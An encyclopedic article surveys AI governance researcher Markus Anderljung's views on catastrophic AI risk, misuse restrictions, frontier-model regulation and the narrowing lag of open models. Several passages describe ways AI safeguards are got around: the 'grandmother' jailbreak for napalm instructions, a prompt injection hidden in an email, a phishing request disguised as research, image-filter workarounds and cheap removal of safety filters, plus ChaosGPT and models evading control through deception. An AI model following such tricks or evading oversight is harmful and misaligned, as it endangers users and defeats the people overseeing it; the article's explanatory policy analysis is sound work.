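# Markus Anderljung's views on catastrophic AI risk

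## Anderljung's work and the early record of his views

Markus Anderljung is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle artificial intelligence. He works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that began as part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he focuses on rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. Since 2020 he has written and spoken about the harm that advanced AI could do and what governments and companies should do beforehand. Some of this work is his alone, but much of it has co-authors, 25 of them in one case.

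Anderljung studied the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, worked as a management consultant in Stockholm, and then ran the Swedish branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He joined GovAI in 2018 as a project manager. For much of 2022 he was on secondment to the UK government's Cabinet Office as a senior specialist advising on the country's approach to AI regulation, according to the introduction to his 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He later became GovAI's director of policy and research and a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to GovAI's profile page, *Markus Anderljung*. By 2026 GovAI's *Team* page listed him as Principal Researcher.

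Anderljung came to AI governance while looking for useful work, not as a theorist of AI disaster. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat*, a conversation with his colleague Ben Garfinkel recorded while Anderljung was a project manager, he recalled looking for organisations that could use a consultant who understood research. He applied to several, including GovAI, and said AI governance was "just part of a broader class of areas that seemed useful".

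### Misuse, accidents and structure

Writers on AI risk often sort it by cause. Misuse is using AI to cause harm on purpose, as when a fraudster fakes an executive's voice to get a password from an employee. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting someone. Structural risk is the risk of harm from the situation AI creates, without a bad actor or a faulty system. Suppose AI lets one nuclear power track another's missile submarines. The second country fears losing its deterrent in a first strike, so it has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are defensive and every machine works as designed.

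The structural category and the submarine case both come from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected that the older two-way split looks only at the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed, and that policy then concentrates on that step too. Their historical comparison is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one contested reading this helped cause the war, though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give a rough test for structural causes, which is whether the danger would have stayed about the same if one person or company had behaved differently.

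Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most instructive example is the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched that braking off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The death can therefore be seen as an accident involving the car or as a structural failure at the company, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two, rather than as a separate category of harm.

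Anderljung adopted the vocabulary of Dafoe, who directed GovAI. In *AMA* (2020), an online question-and-answer session he held that September, Anderljung wrote that most AI risk is structural, "as opposed to stemming from malicious use or accidents". He gave three examples: technological unemployment that leads to political instability, competitive pressure, and a fall in the value of labour that undermines liberal values.

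This is the clearest statement about the sources of AI risk that Anderljung made on his own in these years, but it is only one line in a list of "potentially unusual views" that others had encouraged him to post to start a discussion. He attached no argument or number. "Majority" describes a share of the risk, not its total size, so he could have written the line whether he thought catastrophe likely or remote. His examples, unemployment and the declining value of labour, would weaken a society over years, and he does not mention human extinction or a machine that escapes control here.

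Another problem with the wording is that Anderljung contrasted structural risk with misuse and accidents, as if each harm had one cause, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used the Uber case to show that a single harm can have several. Whether his claim is true therefore depends on which causes count, and he did not specify this. If only the last step before the harm counts, much AI risk is accident or misuse, but if deeper causes count, nearly all of it is structural, since almost every developer works under competition.

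The label also affects whom people hold responsible. In the comments on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural", by contrast, suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Two of Anderljung's examples fit that sense well enough, because no single firm sets the value of labour. Competitive pressure fits it less well, because a developer that skips safety work to keep up with a rival has still chosen to skip it.

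Three years later, Anderljung drew on the same elements but related them differently. When Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked why governance is essential, he described a default course on which competition determines what companies build and release. This leads to accidents, because the systems are hard to control, and to misuse, because people can turn them to dangerous ends. He did not use the word "structural" in that answer, but he treated competition as the reason accidents and misuse happen, which is closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's proposal than his 2020 statement was.

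### What counts as evidence of his views

Interviews that Anderljung gave alone are the best evidence of what he personally thinks. But much of the 80,000 Hours conversation concerns the 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI models (highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities), which had 26 authors, including staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anderljung told Rodriguez that he would mostly summarise the paper but would also offer his own takes, "saying things that other authors will disagree with". His interviews therefore mix the group's position with his own views, some of which are missing from the group's papers.

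A joint paper shows what Anderljung was willing to sign, but not which sentences he wrote, which he argued for, and which he accepted because someone else cared about them more. With 26 signatories from companies, universities and think tanks, the text is probably a compromise they could all accept, which may be milder or stronger than any one author's opinion.

Surveys are even weaker evidence of Anderljung's views, because they report what the respondents think. In 2020 he was part of a group that asked AI researchers when machines would reach human-level intelligence, repeating a survey the same researchers had answered in 2016. His involvement shows that he thought such forecasts were worth collecting, and he also listed AI forecasting among the kinds of expertise he wanted more of at GovAI.

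### The stakes in the work of 2020 to 2022

The documents bearing Anderljung's name from these years rarely mention catastrophe. The clearest example is a set of comments on a draft AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. According to GovAI's summary, the comments urged NIST to put more emphasis on low-probability, high-impact risks, especially catastrophic ones. This is a point about method as much as about AI, since a framework that ranks hazards by how often they occur will neglect the rare one that matters most. The comments don't explain how a catastrophe would come about.

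*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, another article Anderljung co-wrote, describes the stakes more broadly. It belongs to a line of research on verifiable claims, which are statements by AI developers about their systems that outsiders can check. According to its summary, the potential for harm is as vast as the range of uses, and growing awareness of the risks has eroded confidence in AI. That loss of confidence is a real harm, though much less serious than a disaster.

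There is less evidence of Anderljung's views on research impact statements. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to describe the broader effects of their work on society. Anderljung listed GovAI's research on this requirement among the projects he had been especially involved in, and said that Carolyn Ashurst and Carina Prunkl led it. He did not say there what harm the statements might prevent.

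His interest in European regulation is better documented. In 2020 he explained the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond the EU. In his account, the EU is a large market that cannot move elsewhere, so companies have a strong incentive to stay in it and obey its rules, which tend to be stricter than those of other countries. When it makes no sense to build a separate product for each market, a company applies the EU standard everywhere. It then has a motive to press for the same standard in other countries, where legislators may be tempted to copy it anyway. He concluded that the EU was much more likely than the US to determine the law that AI companies must follow. He saw ways the mechanism could fail for AI and said he would be "very keen to see someone start researching" them. The 2022 report on the Brussels Effect and AI examined whether the EU's coming AI law would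 spread in this way.

Anderljung argued for the work on the basis of its influence. If EU rules become global rules, a person who improves them improves regulation around the world. That reason applies equally to someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about the end of civilisation. Anderljung named no particular harm in making the case.

In June 2021, Anderljung and Carlier compiled a research agenda, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (2021), from suggestions by people across GovAI. The topics are not necessarily the compilers' own, and including one is a weaker commitment than signing a paper. Titles include the influence of American nuclear strategists in the early Cold War, nuclear safety in China, and "Transformative AI and the Challenge of Inequality". The last is close to the worry about labour that Anderljung had voiced nine months earlier.

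The same caution applies to a remark in the Effective Altruism conversation, because Anderljung was restating a colleague's argument to move the conversation along. Garfinkel had compared AI with the arrival of agriculture, which brought states and hierarchy and made slavery a massive institution. Anderljung replied that the bad consequences of such transitions had been "permanent structural effects, like slavery being more economically viable". The remark fits his view that most AI risk is structural, and it adds the idea of permanence, which would make a slow harm very large.

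By the summer of 2022, Anderljung was setting priorities for a team. On 1 August, in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, Anderljung (2022) wrote that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years "to prepare the world for advanced AI". The version on GovAI's own site lists the team's first three topics: compute governance (using control over computing power to govern AI), the internal governance of AI companies, and regulation. One sample goal was to have outside experts examine the most powerful models without spreading those models' capabilities. Anderljung did not describe what might go wrong if the world were unprepared. The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers would mostly have known of such dangers already, but this does not show which ones he had in mind.

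### The Inside View interview

The fullest explanation of his approach from this period is an interview with Michaël Trazzi for the podcast *The Inside View*. It almost certainly dates from 2022, before November. The outline in Trazzi's *Markus Anderljung–AI Policy* begins with policy opinions from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. These are probably the opinions collected in *Spicy takes about AI policy (Clark, 2022)*, where Clark complained that governments were too far behind the technology to know how to regulate it. The episode is also missing from the run of releases in Trazzi's *The Inside View* feed that starts on 3 November 2022.

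In *Markus Anderljung on the AI Policy Landscape*, Anderljung advised people who want to change what AI companies do to look for a problem that AI is causing now, or one the companies will soon feel, and solve it in a way that also prepares the company and the world for more advanced systems. He gave the political reason that more people, inside the company and outside it, would want to help. Similarly, he recommended looking for policies that are "robust to worldviews", because people's credences (the probabilities they assign) about human-level machine intelligence "differ widely", and a measure that makes sense only if very powerful systems arrive within twenty years or so will be hard to push through.

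One could read this as a view about risk. A person who is unsure whether human-level AI is coming might favour measures that would help either way, even if nobody else needed convincing. The 2020 session offers a little support for this reading. Anderljung reasoned there about scenarios in which AI "doesn't look radically different from other tech" and expected the public to be a powerful force in them, so he evidently thought such futures worth planning for.

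But the reasons he gave Trazzi concern who will join a coalition and what will get through to listeners who disagree. Those reasons depend on whether other people expect human-level AI soon, not on Anderljung's own uncertainty. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that AI was "definitely the most important technology of this coming century", which does not sound like someone hedging against the possibility that AI will turn out to be ordinary. His advice is best read as advice about persuasion. He called the coalition only "part of the reason", so he may have had others, but the interview is poor evidence of how likely he thought catastrophe was.

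Applied strictly, the robustness rule excludes measures that are worth having only if very powerful systems arrive, even if most of the catastrophic risk lies in that case. Anderljung hedged the rule with "in general" and "a lot of the times", and he did not apply it strictly himself. One idea he found promising in the same interview was a scale on which developers who use more computing power take on more responsibility, which makes most sense to people who already expect larger systems to be more dangerous. He also wanted outside scrutiny of the most powerful models without handing them to many different actors, partly because he doubted that a company like Facebook would ever agree to share its newsfeed algorithm so widely. By the following year, his main request to governments was to regulate frontier models, "especially the next generation", which nobody had yet built.

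## Deliberate misuse and how society can withstand it

Although Anderljung had called most AI risk structural in 2020, he and Julian Hazell, a GovAI colleague, wrote about misuse in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). They limit the term "misuse" to intentional harm, which excludes incompetent use. They acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harmful, so they consider only cases that large parts of society would condemn. They argue that some misuses will justify limits on what AI systems can do or who can use them, even though ordinary users will also lose some benefits.

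### The Misuse Chain and the cost of restrictions

The paper divides misuse into stages called the Misuse Chain. Someone first needs the means, then carries out the misuse and causes harm, and afterwards victims and authorities respond. Companies and governments can step in at any stage. With fake pornographic images, for example, a developer can remove sexual images from the training data so that the model generates them poorly. A social media platform can take down the images that people still make, and courts can punish whoever made them.

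The means of misuse include more than AI. Someone with a formula for a poison still needs the ingredients, and an AI-written propaganda campaign needs accounts that look real. A "capability restriction" can therefore apply to a model, the computing power behind it, or a chemical.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late in the chain, because more is known by then. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from a security professional, and the developer often can't tell which. Early restrictions therefore tend to catch more innocent users. The authors call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they propose estimating it by multiplying two ratios:

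- The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuses divided by the total value of legitimate uses.
- The Targetedness Ratio is the share of misuses that a restriction catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, multiplied by its average effect on those misuses relative to its average effect on those uses.

(The paper's wording inverts the second ratio, but its equation and the rest of its argument treat a high value as good.) The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it.

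Suppose a model has one misuse for every thousand legitimate uses, and the average misuse does a hundred times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 30. The product of the two ratios is 3, meaning the filter prevents three times as much harm as the value it destroys. If it blocked 30% of legitimate uses instead, the product would be 0.3 and the filter would do more harm than good. For rare disasters, the average harm is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because there are few past cases.

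The paper also gives three conditions that together warrant restricting a capability and require no calculation: other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a targeted way to intervene exists. Nuclear weapons illustrate the first condition. Defending against them is difficult and deterrence risks escalation, so states try to limit who can get them.

The abstract joins the three conditions with "and", but Anderljung and Hazell loosened this later that year in a blog post, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, writing that restrictions are most warranted when "some or all" of the conditions hold. If all three were required, a grave danger with no targeted remedy would have to go unrestricted. Anderljung and Hazell reject that result, since they allow that even fairly blunt restrictions may be justified if the harm is severe enough.

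### Toxins, phishing and fake images

The most dangerous of the paper's three case studies comes from drug discovery. In 2021 two researchers experimented with MegaSyn, a machine-learning system that proposes new molecules. The system normally rewards likely biological activity and penalises likely toxicity. The researchers reversed the toxicity setting by swapping a 1 and a 0, then ran the system for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It listed more than 40,000 candidate toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX.

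Anderljung and Hazell find that this case meets all three conditions. Defenders could not protect every place an attacker might strike, and punishment after a chemical attack comes too late, so the police would ideally catch the attacker at the planning stage. The harm could be severe even if drug discovery does more good overall. A targeted restriction is also available. If developers offered these systems only through an online interface, they could block molecules above a set level of toxicity and let approved researchers apply for exceptions, for example to work on countermeasures. They could also log who generated what. Few drug developers want a lethal molecule, so the filter would do little to hinder legitimate users.

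A determined group could build its own version of MegaSyn without the filter, because the researchers had built the original from public data and software. The authors still think it is worth reducing the number of people who can do harm. They also think that measures outside AI, such as having chemical suppliers screen their orders, probably matter more.

Anderljung pointed to another downside of the study in his 80,000 Hours interview. The researchers did not release the toxins, but their study made it widely known that the method plausibly works, and he expected this to lead some people to try it.

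Spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a tailored message to trick a particular person into revealing information, is harder to restrict. A fraudulent message can look just like a marketing email, so a filter that stops one will often stop the other. Hazell got GPT-4 to draft a phishing message aimed at a politician by telling it that he was a cybersecurity researcher, which is a legitimate reason to ask for one.

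Image filters have a similar weakness. A user can get around a ban on violence by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, while a ban on sexual words might block a request for a swimmer doing the breast stroke. In both cases the paper favours restrictions that make later stages work better, such as watermarks that help platforms recognise AI images, or records of users who repeatedly make suspicious requests.

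Of the three, only the toxin case could plausibly kill a large number of people by itself. Fake images degrade their victims and can mislead voters. Phishing gives an attacker access, so its worst outcome depends on what the stolen password protects. Biological weapons could be more dangerous than chemical ones because disease can spread from person to person. In their blog post, Anderljung and Hazell warned that people could use scientific AI systems to design biological weapons more destructive than known pathogens.

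Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) published a revised version of the paper, *Protecting society from AI misuse*, in the journal *AI & Society*. The new abstract cites concern about AI-enabled bioweapons as a motive for DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers are buying. It keeps the same three case studies and the prediction that people will increasingly use AI to cause harm as systems improve. Anderljung and his co-authors now write that restrictions are warranted "in some circumstances" when the conditions hold, which is slightly more cautious than their 2023 recommendation. The abstract makes no new claim about how likely a catastrophe is.

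### The minefield

Anderljung did not expect restrictions to hold forever. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared society to a group of people crossing a minefield with the leading AI companies in front. Regulation should make those companies find each mine before they step on it. A mine might be a way of training a model that lets it produce biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks that defenders struggle to stop. Once the companies have found a mine, someone has to flag it for the people behind, which in practice means making a rule against building that kind of model.

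He thought such rules would not be fully effective, because some developers would work in secret and the cost of training a given model would keep falling. Society would therefore also have to learn to live safely with capabilities that had once been too dangerous.

The minefield analogy suits accidents better than misuse. People crossing a minefield want to avoid the mines, but a terrorist wants to find one, and a flag would show where it is. Anderljung saw a similar problem in safety testing, and suggested that testers might sometimes have to announce that a model "has big risks" without revealing what they got it to do. Because flags help least against people who intend harm, disarming the mines matters most for misuse.

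Anderljung wanted to use licences to give society time to prepare for each generation of models before it spread. The most capable models would stay under tight control while older ones circulated freely. He expected the newer models to help society prepare. He guessed that if companies had built GPT-7 into the whole economy, it could defend against most of what people might attempt with GPT-4. He gave biological weapons as an example of a danger for which this lead helps less, because the danger depends mainly on whether someone can make the weapon at all.

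### Adapting to capabilities that have spread

Anderljung returned to disarming the next year as senior author of a paper on what society can do once a capability is widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. It compares adaptation to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

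Their main argument for adaptation is that control over models weakens as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government policing a fixed level of capability would have to monitor ever smaller developers, and perhaps one day individuals.

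The paper sorts adaptive measures by when they take effect, using spear phishing as its running example. Avoidance makes an attack harder or more costly to attempt, for example by hiding employees' contact details. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training or a rule that a second person must approve access to sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds, for example by having false documents already planted among the real ones. For an attack on the power grid, remedies include backup generators for hospitals and drills for restarting the network. Bernardi and colleagues do not say how likely any of these attacks is.

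The 2024 adaptation paper differs from the 2023 misuse paper mainly in terminology and emphasis. Screening chemical orders, for example, counted as a capability restriction in 2023 because it limits a means of causing harm, but under the 2024 definitions it is avoidance, a form of adaptation. The 2023 paper is about when to restrict AI models, whereas the 2024 paper starts from the assumption that such restrictions will fall short.

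The AI policy researcher Helen Toner takes the argument further in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She disputes the view that only a strict and lasting regime to stop dangerous models from spreading can prevent catastrophic misuse. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large enough plot of land a suspect. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Toner proposes treating the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", a time to work on things like vaccines, disease monitoring and better security for infrastructure.

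Anderljung and Toner disagree less than the title of her essay implies. He also expected some people to get around restrictions, and she supports limited ones that lengthen the buffer. But he wanted governments to license frontier developers, while her essay is mostly about preparing everyone else. Toner also concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast, and she does not present it as a solution to AI systems escaping human control. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to loss of control, with measures such as human approval for high-stakes decisions.

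### A shorter gap than Anderljung expected

All these plans depend on how long the buffer lasts. In 2023 Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that open models, which anyone can download and run, were "maybe two years-ish" behind the best models. He guessed that the gap might grow a little because companies were becoming more reluctant to publish and commercial pressure would bring more money into frontier models, but he said it was hard to tell.

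It has shrunk instead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the average lag since January 2026 at about four months on a combined index of capabilities, slightly wider than in October 2025. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) placed the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo 93 and 177 days behind the frontier, respectively.

The lag is somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the UK's AI Safety Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private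 data.

Anderljung's two-year figure was a rough estimate that nobody measured on these scales, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. But even the longest newer estimate is under a year, and his guess about the direction was wrong.

A shorter gap supports his claim that restrictions leak, but weakens his plan for dealing with the leaks. Few governments could pass a DNA screening law or overhaul the security of their power companies in four months. Defenders would also have a smaller advantage. Anderljung imagined them using GPT-7 against attackers with GPT-4, but Epoch AI compares the present gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Society would therefore have to start adapting before a capability appears, based on a forecast. It may have longer to prepare for misuse by a lone amateur, since an open model can still need expensive hardware. Toner estimates that it takes a couple of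 years before a capability can run on a good laptop.

The shorter gap also affects advice that Anderljung signed in 2024, in response to NIST's request for comments on draft guidance about misuse. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues recommended that developers not openly release a model more capable than all existing ones. That rule never covers an open model three or four months behind the leader, even if the model has capabilities that were too dangerous to release the year before. Their other advice, to assess risks more thoroughly before any open release of a highly capable model, still applies.

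### What AI adds to existing dangers

The case for restrictions assumes that AI makes attacks more likely or more harmful, which can be disputed. For example, a chemist who can already make VX gains little from a list of 40,000 other poisons, and someone who can't make VX probably can't make the others either. On this objection, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with textbooks, search engines and ordinary tools.

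In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) propose checking whether a system could serve a given malicious purpose at all, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. The MegaSyn experiment provides evidence only on the first point. For phishing, there is some evidence on the third, since Anderljung and Hazell cite discussions of language models on criminal forums. Among their case studies, MegaSyn therefore has the least evidence of misuse, although its possible harm is the greatest.

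The Misuse-Use equation can accommodate the objection, although the paper does not make this explicit. If an attacker blocked by a filter can do 90% as much harm by other means, the filter prevents only a tenth of the harm it seems to. In the example above, the product would fall from 3 to 0.3, so a filter that looked worthwhile would do more harm than good.

Anderljung accepted that the danger was small at the time. In the 2024 comments to NIST, Schuett and colleagues counted at least 180 public models large enough to meet the draft's definition and thought "few, if any" presented serious risks. They asked for studies of how much models actually help people, and warned that a model might do well on a weapons-knowledge test only because it had memorised the answers.

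The best reply is that the marginal risk is low for current models but may not be for later ones, and nobody can recall an open model after its release. A government that waits for proof of harm may get it too late. The evidence on biological risk has already changed. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool, it said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner quoted that statement and concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

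A statement like that rests on a developer's tests, and a successful attack needs more than advice. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, still lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental validation among the barriers to misuse. It adds that insiders, unscreened suppliers and DNA orders split into fragments can weaken these barriers. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3% of software tools for biological design had any safeguards in 2025, and eight of 13 tools that one investigation rated high-risk are open-source.

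DNA screening avoids much of the dispute over marginal risk, because it can stop a dangerous order whether or not the customer used AI. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the most promising point to intervene, since each order reveals the sequence and the buyer. By its count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work on the problem full-time.

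## The 2023 argument for regulating before harm appears

Anderljung's fullest case for acting before anyone has proof of harm is the July 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It argues that governments should oversee the most capable general-purpose models while companies are still developing them, because by the time a model has hurt people it may be too late to take it back. The paper has 24 authors and states that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. But Anderljung was one of six lead authors and one of two contacts for readers, so it is better evidence of what he thinks than most of his joint work.

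### Models that could be dangerous

By the paper's definition, a frontier model is one that could have capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm. Such harm could be "significant physical harm or the disruption of key societal functions on a global scale", through either misuse or accident. The authors give four examples of capabilities that might qualify:

- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
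- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with little instruction from the user
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception and concealment

Anderljung and his co-authors set no threshold in deaths or damage, and their definition does not mention human extinction. A table of example risk levels roughly indicates the scale they had in mind. Its worst case is an AI assistant that can design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself. They also judge a capability by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to existing risk.

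"Frontier AI Regulation" says that models deployed at the time "do not yet appear to possess" capabilities that meet this standard, but it describes early signs of them. One research group had connected a language model to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory, and reported that the model was sometimes willing to plan and carry out workable syntheses of illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

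Much of the argument depends on the word "could" in the definition. A rule that applies before training cannot depend on tests of the model, and the authors did not think anyone could reliably predict which model would be the first dangerous one. They therefore suggested a rough proxy, such as training with more than 10^26 computing operations. Probably no developer had yet used that much, and the computing alone would have cost around $100 million. The authors accepted that such a rule would cover some harmless models. Anderljung expected it to affect few of them, telling 80,000 Hours that companies were releasing fewer than a dozen frontier systems a year.

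The definition leaves out narrow systems such as the drug-discovery program MegaSyn. "Frontier AI Regulation" argues that more targeted laws can deal with a system built to design toxins, because its developer can foresee the harm. The paper's concern is general-purpose models whose developers do not know what the models can do.

### Why waiting could be too late

The argument rests on three problems. The first is the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, which Anderljung explained on the podcast by distinguishing a model's training loss from its skills. Loss measures how badly a model does at its training task, which for a language model is predicting the next piece of text. Loss falls fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data, but they can't tell from the predicted loss which useful or dangerous tasks the model will have learned.

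Anderljung gave the example of a model learning to add two four-digit numbers. It might first learn only that the answer has four or five digits and guess the rest, so nearly all its answers are wrong. To do better, it has to learn a way to add the numbers, and once it does, its score can rise sharply.

Developers can also miss an ability that a model already has. A general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) write in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a shorter article for the legal site Lawfare, that researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helps to tell the model to think step by step.

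Connecting a model to other software can also change what it does. Anderljung described ChaosGPT, an agent someone built on an existing model and told to destroy humanity. It searched for the most powerful weapons, kept returning to the same Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted a few tweets. He enjoyed the story, but thought agents like it would most likely work in the future. A company that had tested only its chatbot would know little about what such an agent could do.

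The second problem, the Deployment Safety Problem, is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Sometimes nobody intends the harm, and the developer has failed to specify or enforce what the model should do. In other cases the model follows instructions from an attacker, who might hide them in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out the user's private data. Users can also get around a model's safeguards themselves. In April 2023 one got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story. Developers know they have to guard against requests for napalm, but they can't design a specific safeguard for a capability they haven't discovered.

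The third is the Proliferation Problem. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse a model than could have built it. Models spread when developers publish them, when competitors reproduce them, and when someone steals or leaks them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. Within a week, people had posted them on several websites. People who obtain a copy of a model may also be able to remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study that removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* still describes open release as an important public good in general, and calls for more restraint only with frontier models.

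On the podcast, Anderljung said he was worried about a model that runs into all three problems in turn. Suppose a company trains a new model, tests it for help with biological weapons and finds nothing alarming. It adds filters and releases the model, and a few months later someone steals the weights and posts them online. Then a user discovers that the model, given a certain prompt and access to laboratory software, can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The company can tighten its filters or shut down its service, but it can do nothing about the copies, which people can run privately without filters. If the user keeps the discovery secret, the first evidence to reach a regulator might be an outbreak. A law passed in response could prevent another such model, but copies of this one would still be in circulation.

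The theft matters in this scenario because the company could otherwise withdraw the model from its servers, even after discovering the danger late. The argument against waiting is therefore stronger for open or stolen models than for well-guarded ones, unless a single use is enough to cause the disaster.

The proposed rules therefore apply before a model's weights can spread. Developers would assess the model's dangers before release, let outsiders check the assessment, base the release decision on it, and keep monitoring afterwards. If the tests left real doubt, a developer might keep the weights away from high-risk parties and watch the model closely for, say, 12 months. Because thieves can steal the weights before release, the paper also considers licences to develop frontier models as well as to deploy them.

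### The dispute over sudden jumps

The first problem is the most contested. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with the same independent probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Scoring that gives credit for near misses would show the model improving steadily, but a test that accepts only perfect answers shows a leap.

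In an appendix, Anderljung and his co-authors reply that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters. For example, people care how often a self-driving car crashes. Partial-credit scores also help forecasters only if they know beforehand which score will track the real ability. One score might reward a wrong answer for being numerically close, while another might reward a method with only one wrong step, and the two would lead to different forecasts.

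This is a fair reply, but if progress is smooth on some measure, capabilities may be predictable in principle, and researchers lack the right measure. The paper itself calls for more research on prediction. The objection also weakens Anderljung's arithmetic example. He described a model that switches from guessing to calculating, but the five-digit case produces a similar curve without any switch, so the curve alone is not evidence of a switch.

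The case for early regulation doesn't depend on sudden jumps, though, only on developers discovering a dangerous capability late. Untested tasks, new prompts and added tools can delay discovery even if every underlying skill improves smoothly. Anderljung and Korinek make the argument this way in their 2024 article, relying on examples such as the nine-month delay with GPT-3 and leaving out sudden jumps.

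Smooth progress can also carry a model past a danger point, and people can prepare for that only if they can forecast roughly when it will happen. The white paper noted that forecasters had underestimated progress on machine-learning tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) later underestimated progress in hacking, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and two newer models then "substantially exceeded" even that trend. The institute could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump. Such errors can leave too little time for a government that needs a year to prepare.

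### Claude Mythos Preview

One of those two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, is the closest test so far of the paper's warning about cyberattacks. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the general-purpose model autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

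In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. The trend would have reached that level around November. It was unclear how much Mythos helped find flaws in practice, because both reports of new flaws and spending on the search for them had surged.

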